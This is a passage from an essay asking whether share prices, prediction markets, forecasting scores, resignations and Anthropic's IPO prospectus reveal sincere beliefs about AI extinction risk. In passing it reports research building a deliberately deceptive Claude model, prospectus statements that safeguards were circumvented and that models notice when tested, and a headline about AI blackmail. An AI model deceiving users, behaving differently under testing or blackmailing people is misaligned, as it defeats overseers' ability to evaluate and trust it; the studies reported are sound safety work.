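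The two studies partly conflict. Björkegren found no clear difference between releases that made Metaculus forecasters expect general AI sooner and releases that made them expect it later, while Andrews and Farboodi found a large one. Björkegren's sample mixes open and closed models, whose opposite effects could hide such a difference. Andrews and Farboodi say their results stay similar when they add releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, but their expanded sample still leaves out many of the open models in Björkegren's. There are only a few dozen releases to study, so neither result is secure enough to show what investors believe about the end of the world.

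### Why share prices are less informative still

Share prices seem to reflect beliefs about AI more directly than bond yields do, since investors can buy shares in companies that profit from it, such as Nvidia. But a high share price doesn't show that investors think extinction is unlikely, because they may only expect large profits if everyone survives.

Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $3 next year, investors want a return of 7% a year, and they expect dividends to grow by 4% a year forever. The share should cost $3 / (0.07 − 0.04), or $100. If news about AI makes investors begin to fear a 1% chance of extinction each year, they will want a return of about 8% in the years when they survive, and the price should fall to $75. But if the same news also makes them expect dividends to grow by 5% a year, the price will return to $100. Someone who sees only the price can't tell whether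 investors have become both more hopeful and more afraid or haven't changed their minds.

Share prices are even harder to interpret if AI raises growth across the whole economy, because that growth raises both future dividends and the real interest rate at which investors discount them. Chow and colleagues show that share prices can then rise or fall, depending on how strongly people prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. With a risk aversion of 2 in the earlier formula, one extra percentage point of economic growth adds about one point to dividend growth but two points to the interest rate, so share prices fall even though investors have become more optimistic.

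Comparing two companies' share prices doesn't reveal extinction risk either, because the risk cancels out, as it does in the ratio between two bonds. If Nvidia and a supermarket chain paid their dividends on the same dates, a greater chance of extinction would lower both share prices by the same percentage. Investors may expect more of Nvidia's profits to come in the distant future, in which case its shares would fall further. But an ordinary rise in interest rates would have the same effect, so a larger fall in Nvidia's shares wouldn't by itself show that investors feared extinction.

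Andrews and Farboodi also applied their method to Nvidia's shares and to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and found that neither moved much differently around model releases than on randomly chosen dates. Investors may have learned nothing new about profits or danger from the releases, or their hopes and fears may have offset each other.

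## What do prediction markets and forecasting platforms add?

Nvidia's share price reflects beliefs about AI along with everything else that affects the company's profits. An *event contract* is easier to interpret because it depends on one stated event. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a No contract does the reverse. People conventionally read a Yes price of 60 cents as a 60% chance, as HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) explains. At that price, a trader who thinks the chance is 70% expects to gain 10 cents by buying Yes, and one who thinks it is 50% expects to gain the same amount by buying No for 40 cents.

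A market price gives only an approximate probability. On 4 November 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 65.5% chance of a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents, so buying both meant paying 105.6 cents for a guaranteed dollar. Buying No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents, and the displayed 65.5% was the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3. Anyone who thought the probability was between 62.7% and 68.3% had no reason to trade.

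### What the platforms show about AI

Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where people bet real money. Manifold works similarly but uses a play currency called mana. Metaculus users submit probabilities or ranges of dates instead of trading contracts. The site combines these into a community forecast and scores each user once the answer is known.

Most of the real money in AI contracts is on commercial questions. By 28 October, traders had traded $6 million on the timing of Anthropic's share sale, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026). A Kalshi contract on which company will have the best AI at the end of the year had drawn $8.7 million by August, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* reproduces another contract, on artificial general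 intelligence, or AI about as capable as a person. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) quotes a price relevant to Cowen's advice to buy put options.

Most questions about extinction are on the platforms that don't use real money. One of the busiest, listed on Dillard's *Manifold Creator* page, has 814 traders. The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) sets a threshold just short of extinction. Both sites also have questions about when general AI will arrive. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the rules of a Metaculus question, and Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* sets an easier standard.

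| Platform | Question (exact wording in quotation marks) | Reading | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Which company will have the best AI at the end of 2026 | Anthropic 66.2%, OpenAI 14.5%, xAI 9.4% | 14 Aug 2026 |
| Kalshi | "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?" | Before 2027, 15%; before 2028, 26%; before 2030, 44% | 3 Apr 2026 |
| Polymarket | AI bubble bursts by the end of 2026 | 6% | 10 Oct 2026 |
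| Manifold | "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100" | 14% | 12 June 2026 |
| Manifold | "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" | Average 2036 | 18 Apr 2026 |
| Metaculus | The same question | Median Oct 2032 | 26 July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" | Median 23 Aug 2028 | 26 July 2026 |
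| Metaculus | "Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?" | 2% | 29 Oct 2025 |

Contract titles can mislead. Kalshi's OpenAI contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, so its price depends on the company's publicity as well as its technology. In contracts on the "best AI", the winner is whichever model leads a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The head of a company that sells AI forecasts, who analyzed prediction markets for Asterisk (2026), thinks AI contracts like these are too poor in quality to help anyone make a decision.

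Manifold's 2036 is an average and Metaculus' 2032 is a median, so the two dates don't necessarily conflict. If the only possible dates were 2029, 2032 and 2047, all equally likely, the median would be 2032 and the average 2036.

The two extinction figures are harder to reconcile. If AI wipes out humanity, the population will be below 5,000, so the Metaculus event should be at least as likely as the Manifold one, yet its probability is a seventh as high. The readings are seven months apart and come from different people, which may explain part of the gap, but there is also a reason to expect almost any number from such questions.

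### Why an extinction price is uninformative

If an exchange offered a contract on whether AI will kill everyone within four years, nobody could collect on a Yes share. A No share would pay $1 after four years if humanity survived, so it would work like a bond.

If ordinary bonds pay 4% a year, a trader could instead invest about 85 cents in them and have $1 after four years (1/1.04⁴ ≈ 0.855). The bonds would also be worthless to her if everyone died, so she should pay no more than about 85 cents for No, whether she thinks extinction is 1% or 60% likely. Fear of extinction might make her save less, but it gives her no reason to prefer one investment over the other.

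Suppose Yes is trading at 15 cents. A sceptic who thinks the risk is zero could push the price down by buying No, but No costs 85 cents and would earn him only the 4% he can get elsewhere. The price can therefore stay at 15% even if every trader is a sceptic. It can also be 5% when every trader is terrified, because they have no use for a Yes contract that pays after their deaths. A speculator might buy Yes to resell it to someone more frightened, but she would be betting on other people's opinions.

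The range of meaningless prices grows with the length of the contract.

| Time until settlement | Most that No is worth today, at 4% interest | Yes price that can persist when nobody fears extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96 cents | 4% |
| 4 years | 85 cents | 15% |
| 10 years | 68 cents | 32% |
| 74 years (2026 to 2100) | 5 cents | 95% |

Paying interest to traders doesn't solve the problem. The essay *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* mentions a Polymarket contract on the 2028 presidential election that pays 4% a year. If an exchange did the same for our extinction contract, No would be worth nearly a full dollar, and the price of Yes could fall from 15% to almost nothing without anyone changing their mind about AI.

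Manifold's users can bet their mana on questions that settle sooner. scrooge mcduck, in *scrooge mcduck's shortform*, gives this as a reason why even betting No on extinction is unappealing there, and thinks the extinction markets trade more like opinion polls. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such markets, calls them "mana-weighted polls". The 14% may well reflect what Manifold's users think, with those who have the most mana counting most, but users have no financial reason to answer honestly.

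### Scores that only survivors receive

Metaculus avoids the problem of tying up money, but its scores have the same flaw. Under the Brier score, a forecaster with credence *p* who reports *q* normally risks a penalty whether or not the event happens. If AI kills everyone, she won't be there to receive one, so the penalty she can expect to experience is only

(1 − *p*)*q*²

A forecaster's expected Brier penalty is smallest when she reports zero risk of extinction (*q* = 0), whatever she believes. If she believes the risk is 10%, her expected penalty is 0.009 for reporting 10% and zero for reporting 0%. Every other proper scoring rule also favors reporting zero, because forecasts can be scored only if people survive, and in that case the question always resolves to no.

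The flaw also affects questions about smaller disasters. In November 2025 Metaculus put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% (jzima, 2017) and the chance that the population would fall by at least a tenth within five years at 35%. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to extinction and 20% to a fall that large without extinction. Her honest answer to the second question is 30%. But if she only cares about scores she will live to see, she should ignore the futures in which everyone dies and report 20/90, or about 22%.

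Few Metaculus users expect to check their scores in 2100, so many of them probably just write what they think. If so, their forecasts of 1% and 2% are sincere, but not because of the scoring.

### Does money make forecasts more accurate?

For events that people will live to see, betting real money could improve forecasts by giving traders a reason to do research and by making it expensive to bluff. But in the best-known comparison, play-money prices were as accurate as real-money ones. *Prediction Markets* (2004), by Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers, Pennock and colleagues, compared prices for 208 American football games on TradeSports, where people bet real money, and NewsFutures, where they used play money. The favourites on each site won about two-thirds of the time. The paper suggests that real money encourages people to look for information, while play money gives more influence to people who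 have been right before, because being right is the only way to accumulate it.

Football is an easy case for play-money markets, since fans follow it closely without being paid. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), in *Statistical Tests of Real-Money versus Play-Money Prediction Markets*, found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate for events other than sport. AI is probably more like those events, though many people also study it without pay.

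*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober, Stone and colleagues, 2017) compared prediction markets with asking people directly for probabilities. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants to one method or the other and had them forecast 261 geopolitical events. Market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the stated probabilities. But the probabilities from forecasters who worked in teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and made the average more extreme to correct for underconfidence.

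*Are Markets More Accurate than Polls?* (Dana, Atanasov, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) went further by collecting trades and stated beliefs from the same people. Traders had to state their belief on a scale from 0 to 100 before each trade. When combined using similar methods, the stated beliefs were at least as accurate as the prices. Using both was significantly more accurate than using prices alone, so the stated beliefs evidently contained information that the trades did not convey. This suggests that unpaid forecasts can be informative, but the participants had no reason to mislead anyone about foreign elections, whereas Amodei and Huang have a great deal at stake in what people believe about AI.

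The newer exchanges have much more money but no clear advantage in accuracy. Asterisk's analysis covers about 13,500 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to March 2026. Among contracts that lasted at least 90 days, roughly a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter ones, trading volume made no statistically significant difference, perhaps because a few people placed most of the bets. Too few questions on these exchanges matched those on Manifold and Metaculus to allow a comparison.

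Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* (2025), a Vanderbilt paper, examined about 2,500 markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 American election campaign. On PredictIt, which limited how much each person could stake, 93% of the markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, the biggest exchanges. The exchanges offered different questions, so this doesn't show that large bets reduce accuracy, but even identical contracts had different prices on different sites. The Straits Times' *Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar* (2026) cites the paper as evidence that prediction markets are well calibrated, but its results for the biggest exchanges were weaker than that suggests.

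Financial incentives also discourage people from sharing what they know, because someone who notices that a market price is wrong can earn more by trading quietly than by publishing a forecast. People in this summer's Metaculus Cup competed for $5,000, while the company behind the AI forecaster that placed fifth had made about $6,000 since June by betting on Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

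### Does money make them more honest?

We learn less about a person's credence from a trade than from a stated probability. If Hubinger paid 20 cents for a contract that pays $1 if some event happens, we would learn only that he probably thought the event had more than a 20% chance. He might instead be buying the contract as insurance. For example, an Anthropic employee with most of her savings in the company's shares might pay 8 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the AI bubble bursts this year, even if she thinks the chance is only 6%, because she would need the money most in that case.

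This is hedging. The founders of MNX, an AI futures exchange, want to encourage it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. One MNX market lets people bet on the highest score any AI will reach on an index of capabilities by the end of the year. Hedgers make markets more active because they accept an expected loss in exchange for protection against a risk. But their trades can push a price away from what anyone believes unless other traders have enough money to push it back.

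A market price can help us judge how likely an event is, but not whether any particular expert is sincere. The Information reported that AI companies have been trying to stop their employees from using confidential information to bet on things like model releases. Such bets would make prices more accurate, but the employees might say something quite different in public.

### Contracts on earlier events

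Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but traders can bet on a smaller disaster that would come first. Manifold's question *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* can pay its winners because almost everyone would survive. The question elicits traders' beliefs about a disaster of that size, which can then inform an estimate of the risk of a larger one.

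The market's prices imply a 78% chance of such a disaster before 2100, but only eight people had traded on it, so the figure is hardly a considered judgement. The rules also exclude incidents in which the operators knew of the risks but ignored them. If an Anthropic model killed a million people after Hubinger's warning, traders could dispute whether that counted.

Even a reliable market price on whether AI will kill a million people wouldn't give us the probability of extinction. scrooge mcduck points out that in plagues, wars and financial crises, the frequency of disasters falls with their size along a fairly regular curve, and wants to apply the same approach to AI. Suppose a disaster that kills a million people is 10% likely, and each tenfold increase in deaths halves the probability. Four increases bring the toll to ten billion, more than the number of people alive, so extinction would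 have a probability of about 0.6%. If each increase reduced the probability by only 10%, the answer would be 6.6%. Nobody has the data on large AI disasters needed to choose between these rates, and an AI that waited until it could defeat everyone might cause no smaller disasters first.

More money in prediction markets could at least make their prices more reliable. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* suggests putting $1 million behind each of 100 AI questions on Polymarket. Donors could also promise to release $100 million once the forecast for a serious AI-enabled cyberattack passed 5%. But this would give anyone hoping to receive the $100 million a reason to push the forecast past 5% by buying the contract. According to research cited by The Straits Times, fairly small bets can shift political markets.

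### Conditional markets

In a *conditional market*, traders bet on what will happen if something else happens first. If the condition isn't met, the exchange cancels all bets and returns the money. Traders could estimate, for instance, the chance of a million deaths from AI if governments agree to a moratorium. Forecasters on Metaculus answered a series of such conditional questions about AI. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, they once gave a 50% chance that an extreme AI disaster, if one happened, would wipe out most of humanity. Someone who thinks such a disaster is 10% likely can multiply the two to get a 5% chance that it will happen and wipe out most of humanity.

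The method elicits a conditional belief, which is easy to mistake for a belief about cause and effect. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that a bad economy might follow a Democratic victory because the economy was already bad and this led voters to choose the Democrats. Similarly, governments might agree to a moratorium only after several frightening accidents. The chance of a million deaths could then be 20% with a moratorium and 5% without one, even if the moratorium halved the danger.

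The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this difference with the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what it causes, which they can't do with a real moratorium. A conditional market on extinction still has the original flaw, because nobody can collect if the condition is met and everyone dies.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Other proposals score forecasters before the outcome is known. Karger, Monrad, Mellers and colleagues (2021) proposed *reciprocal scoring* in a paper of that name. The organisers split skilled forecasters into two groups and score each person on how well she predicts the other group's median. If her penalty is (*q* − *m*)², where *q* is her forecast and *m* is that median, her best forecast is her expected value of *m*. She can receive her score within weeks, even for a question about 2100.

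The formula doesn't include her own credence. The method relies on her believing that the other group is honest, skilled and looking at the same evidence, because then the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right one. In an experiment on questions whose answers could be checked, Karger and colleagues found that people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored against the actual answers. The 2022 tournament later used the method for its most distant questions.

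Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another group's median works badly for anyone with an unusual opinion. Hinton has said his own view of the risk is above 50%. If he expected the other group's median to be 3%, he would score best by reporting 3%, even if he had excellent reasons for his view. Both groups could agree on a number that was far too low or too high, and everyone would still get a good score.

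A *self-resolving market* is meant to fix this by using a better-informed person as the judge. In the design from *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), forecasters report one after another, and each can see all the earlier reports. After every report, the market has a fixed chance of closing. It then pays most forecasters based on how close they were to the final report.

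Suppose the first forecaster's credence is 10%. The last forecaster will know everything the first revealed and more, but the first can't predict whether that extra information will raise or lower the estimate. If she expected it to raise the estimate, her credence should already be above 10%. So her best guess at an honest final report is 10%, and she should report that.

This proof shows that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. There are other equilibria, such as one where everyone says 5% because they expect the others to, and all are paid well. The proof also assumes that people would agree if they had the same information. Yudkowsky and LeCun have had access to many of the same arguments for years and still disagree completely. If Yudkowsky expected someone like LeCun to report last, Yudkowsky would earn more by giving a low number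 than an honest one.

In a cruder version on Manifold, traders predict what probability experts in 2100 will think people in 2023 should have given to an AI catastrophe. Its creator promises to poll philosophers, superforecasters and superintelligences if humanity still exists. Seventeen traders had put the answer at 38%. The experts polled would be survivors, who might think the danger had been small because they had lived through it.

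### Why the date for general AI moved

The best-known AI forecasts on Metaculus concern when general AI will arrive. Anthony (2020) wrote the question about a "weakly general" system, which has to pass several tests, including a Turing test and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The median forecast date moved earlier during the first half of 2025 and then moved later.

| Date of reading | Median for weakly general AI |
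|---|---|
| 22 Feb 2025 | 21 Oct 2027 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 |
| 31 Aug 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 Aug 2028 |

The median date moved later during a year of rapid progress, but forecasters probably became more optimistic about the speed of AI. A median can move later just because the event hasn't happened yet. At the end of August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If they had learned nothing by July 2026 except that it hadn't arrived, they would have ruled out the dates that had passed, which held roughly a third of the probability, and their median would have moved to about the middle of 2029. The actual median was almost a year earlier than that.

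The median forecast for the first fully general system has hardly moved. It was July 2032 in February 2025, September 2032 in a copy Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, and October 2032 in July 2026. The expected wait therefore shrank by more than a year. But this question also depends on tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test, and the date could slip if nobody runs them.

Both dates are forecasts of when general AI will arrive, not of whether it will cause harm. Suppose that only general AI could kill everyone, and that it has a 60% chance of arriving by September 2036, which is compatible with a median of October 2032. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade then requires at least a one-in-six chance that general AI, if it arrives by September 2036, will also kill everyone by then. If general AI is almost certain to arrive this century, the Metaculus figure of 2%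 by 2100 implies a chance of only about one in fifty. Bringing the arrival date forward by a few years would do little to settle this disagreement, which is mostly about what general AI would do once it existed.

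## Do those who warn act as if they believed it?

Hubinger will never be rewarded for correctly forecasting extinction, but believing the forecast might still change how he and others who warn live and work. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep. He offered that loss as a reason to believe him, telling Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

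Economists call this kind of act a *costly signal*. Michael Spence set out the theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers can't see which applicants are capable, but they can see how much education each has. Suppose a capable worker produces 2 and a less capable one produces 1. Education of level *y* costs the capable worker *y*/2 in money and effort, and costs the less capable one *y*. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a required level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else, so reaching it raises a worker's pay by 1. The capable worker will reach it if *y*\*/2 < 1, and the less capable one won't if *y*\* > 1. Employers can therefore tell the two apart by setting any requirement between 1 and 2, even if neither worker learns anything useful.

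If the requirement were only 0.5, both workers would meet it and employers would learn nothing, even though the education still cost something. A sacrifice is therefore evidence of a belief only if someone who didn't hold the belief would be unwilling to make it. Giving a p(doom) on stage is usually *cheap talk*, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by saying it and faces no penalty if it proves false.

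It is less obvious that giving up shares passes Spence's test. Suppose a researcher would lose $1 million in shares by resigning. If she stayed, she couldn't spend the money until after a period of danger, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger will kill everyone. The shares are worth $900,000 to her and $1 million to a colleague with the same holding who thinks the danger is imaginary, so resigning costs them almost the same. Their reasons for resigning differ more. She may think that her resignation will help to prevent the catastrophe, or that staying would make her partly responsible for it. Her colleague has neither reason to resign, though he might enjoy the attention.

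Giving up the shares is therefore evidence that she feels strongly, but it doesn't show how likely she thinks extinction is. Someone horrified by a 2% chance of extinction might give up more than someone mildly troubled by a 30% chance.

We learn even less from people who stay. Suppose half of the researchers who warn about extinction believe it, and that 2% of the believers resign in a given year, compared with 0.5% of the others. Believers are then four times as likely to resign, so a resignation should raise a listener's confidence that the researcher believes the warning from 50% to 80%. If the researcher stays, it should fall only to 49.6%. Staying is weak evidence of disbelief whenever few believers resign.

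### Powerful or dangerous?

Much of what worried people do would also make sense if they expected AI to be powerful but harmless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 in which he predicted superintelligence within years and warned that nobody could yet control it reliably. He then started an investment fund, which by mid-2025 managed more than $1.5 billion and was invested in companies that would gain from AI, such as chip makers and power suppliers.

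The fund is good evidence that he expects AI to transform the economy, because he would lose money and his reputation as an investor if it didn't. But an enthusiast with no fear of AI could have bought the same shares. American funds' quarterly disclosures also leave out most short sales, so outsiders can't see everything a manager is betting against.

Moving to San Francisco, retraining as an AI researcher or joining Anthropic is ambiguous in the same way. To tell whether people believe AI will be dangerous, and not only powerful, we need to look for acts that someone who expected it to be powerful and safe would avoid. Leaving an AI company just before its shares soar is a better candidate.

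### Four career decisions

Geoffrey Hinton was 75 when he left Google in May 2023. He said he wanted to speak freely, but also that he was getting too old for detailed technical work. Google had bought his small company for $44 million a decade earlier, so he probably didn't need the salary and gave up little by resigning. It may have hurt his pride more to tell *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. Scientists seldom say that about the research that made them famous, and it is hard to see what he gained by saying it.

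Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk when he left OpenAI in April 2024. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have banned him from criticising the company, even though he believed that refusing could cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it wouldn't take back departing employees' vested shares, so he kept them, but his sincerity should be judged by what he expected to lose when he made the decision.

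Kokotajlo had put the chance of AI doom at 70%. If he couldn't have spent the money until the danger had passed, it would have been worth less than a third as much to him, so his belief could have made the sacrifice much smaller. But he might also have refused because he thought it wrong for a company to buy its former employees' silence, a view that someone who put the chance of doom at 5% could also hold strongly.

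Coxon's loss is harder to measure because the value of his shares isn't public. They would have started to vest in early November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. He could have waited two months, taken the shares and then published the same warning. Even if he thought AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, that delay would have used only a small part of the time left. He seems to have left early partly to show that he had nothing to gain.

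He still has shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to Mills, but he accused both companies of recklessness. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reports that he also wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models. Such a ban would probably make his OpenAI shares less valuable.

Other motives could have contributed to his decision. The post made him famous within days, and fame can lead to jobs or funding. He may also have disliked the work, although he told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to race would make it do later. Anger at his employer is therefore a less convincing explanation, but his resignation is also better evidence of his fears than of any wrongdoing at Anthropic.

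Signing an open letter, as AI company employees did with "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, is a smaller sacrifice than resigning if the signers keep their jobs and shares. Some might sign out of loyalty to their colleagues, or because they hope rivals will slow down too. A letter can still show that concern is widespread, which a single resignation can't.

Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic, where his work is at least consistent with his warning. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that in 2023 he was trying to build a version of the company's Claude model that deliberately deceived its users, to find out whether standard training could remove the deception. If he had invented his fear for a share sale in 2026, he probably wouldn't have spent years on this problem beforehand. But he could find the research interesting and well paid whether he thought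 a catastrophe was likely or very unlikely.

### Why do people who warn also build it?

If Amodei really thinks there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", it seems strange that he runs a company that builds AI. Wharton professor David Hsu makes a related complaint in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, saying that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that AI capabilities could outpace safety.

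Anthropic's usual reply is that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, and that a more careful company should be at the front. Vox reported that the company believes it can't lead on safety through theory alone and needs to work on advanced models. Coxon rejects this reasoning but thinks his former colleagues sincerely accept it. He wrote that they understand the stakes but believe "no one else will act responsibly", so they have to do it themselves.

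Suppose Amodei thinks the risk of catastrophe is 25% while Anthropic operates and would be 30% if it closed. If he wants to prevent a catastrophe, he should keep it open. The same is true if he thinks the figures are 2.5% and 3%. His decision depends on whether the company lowers the risk, so his running it is almost no evidence of how high he thinks the risk is. Someone who thought the risk was zero might also run it for the money.

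The reply fails if Anthropic makes the race faster. OpenAI might release models sooner because it has a strong competitor, and investors might put more money into the industry. If the risk were 30% without Anthropic and 32% with it, a worried founder should close the company. Coxon told Mills that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helps people justify pushing ahead. Founders with billions of dollars at stake have an obvious reason to conclude that their company makes the world safer, and they could sincerely believe this even if it were false.

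We could learn more from choices that cost an AI company money but make sense if it is trying to prevent a catastrophe. One is how much computing power it uses for safety work instead of making better products. Anthropic used roughly 6% of its computing power for AI research on safety work in one week of July 2026 that it chose as a sample, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. That sounds low for a company whose chief executive gives a 25% chance of disaster, though safety research may need less computing power than training a new model, and the fraction of researchers working on safety might be much higher. The figure would be more useful alongside comparable ones from OpenAI and Google.

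Another test is whether a company gives up sales. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for any lawful purpose, because lawful purposes could include mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The dispute shows that Anthropic's leaders will risk losing money over a principle. But someone could object to mass surveillance without fearing extinction, so we can't infer from the dispute whether Amodei believes his 25%.

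The most direct test of whether Anthropic believes its warnings would be whether it delayed a model for safety reasons while its competitors released theirs. In September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and ten days later Anthropic released a new version of Opus, one of its most capable models. The release is consistent with Hubinger's view that today's models pose little risk and future ones may be far more dangerous, though critics can call it hypocritical.

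Anthropic's position on slowing down alone is less clear. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the documents for the company's share sale, thezvi concludes that it will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Yet on 19 November, at the ceremony to open trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe and under human control. He added that neither business nor political pressure would change this, WGCU reported. Making the promise required no sacrifice that morning. We would have much better evidence about what he believes if keeping it ever meant losing customers to OpenAI.

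Support for regulation is harder to interpret, because large companies are accused of wanting rules that hurt smaller rivals. Support for the temporary ban that Coxon mentioned would be a better test, since the companies with the most advanced models would have the most to lose. Even then, a company that had fallen behind might support a ban to stop the leader from getting further ahead.

### The warnings in Anthropic's share offering

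On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must provide before selling shares to the public. *Risk factors*, the section on what could go wrong, took up 93 of its 335 pages. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (Hutchinson, ABC News, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that, without appropriate safeguards, sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

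This looks like better evidence than an interview because American law penalises misleading statements to investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains an important falsehood or misleads by leaving out a fact. The company can be liable even if the mistake was innocent.

The law gives lawyers a strong reason to list every risk they can think of. Anthropic's offering was worth about $80 billion. If adding a paragraph removed a one-in-a-million chance of having to refund all of it, the paragraph would be worth $80,000 to the company. Observer's *Major Tech Companies Are Quietly Warning of A.I. Risks in SEC Filings* (2024) notes that companies often use risk factors to prevent shareholder lawsuits. The law firm Jones Walker makes a similar point. In *What Corporate America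 Fears About AI*, Lee (2025) calls the drafting "inherently defensive" and says that companies often copy their peers. More than 70% of S&P 500 companies listed AI as a risk in 2025, up from 12% two years earlier.

Anthropic's IPO filing lists some remote risks. One is that governments come to regard Claude as sentient, which could raise questions of "digital slavery", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Listing this risk does not imply that Anthropic's executives think it is likely.

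Fear of lawsuits doesn't fully explain the warning about extinction, though, because no shareholder would be left to sue. The company had a more practical reason to mention the danger, since frightened governments could restrict AI long before any catastrophe. Anthropic warned that a serious accident involving another company's AI could also lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Leaving out a concern that Hubinger had already expressed openly might also have looked misleading.

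Other AI companies are subject to the same law but have written less about risks. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors. The Straits Times reports that few companies, if any, have told investors that their technology could cause human extinction, so Anthropic's warning wasn't just standard legal language. But its lawyers were probably responding to what Amodei and his staff had said for years, so we shouldn't count the prospectus as separate evidence that they meant it.

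Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by other people, including researchers and regulators. That is true if anyone at the company has raised one, whatever Amodei believes. Thezvi complains that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic downplays the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

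In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court explained that an opinion in a registration statement can count as false if the speaker doesn't hold it. If Anthropic had written "we believe there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone" in its own, a court might have tested whether the company was sincere. Anthropic's lawyers avoided stating a belief or probability that a court could test. Amodei's estimates, which Nolan gives as 10 to 25%, come from his public comments.

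Anthropic was more definite about existing problems. It wrote that people have already circumvented its safeguards, and that its models' awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". American courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described something as only a possibility when it had already happened, so lawyers have good reason to be careful with statements like these. The statements are probably reliable evidence that Anthropic has trouble testing its models, but not of how likely that trouble is to end in extinction.

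Anthropic's leaders became more restrained about AI's dangers in the prospectus, which would be odd if they were inventing those dangers to impress investors. The wording fits better with Coxon's claim that executives soften their fears in public. But the founders also used the danger in their sales pitch. Their letter to shareholders says they started the company partly to help the world "avoid its dangers", and the Boston 25 News article describes AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, as in some ways the company's main selling point. A restrained warning may have been the best way for the company to seem both responsible and safe to invest in.

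The warnings didn't deter investors. On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its original range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The shares rose 17% on the first day of trading. An investor would lose everything in an extinction no matter what she owned, so buying shares doesn't show that she dismissed the danger.

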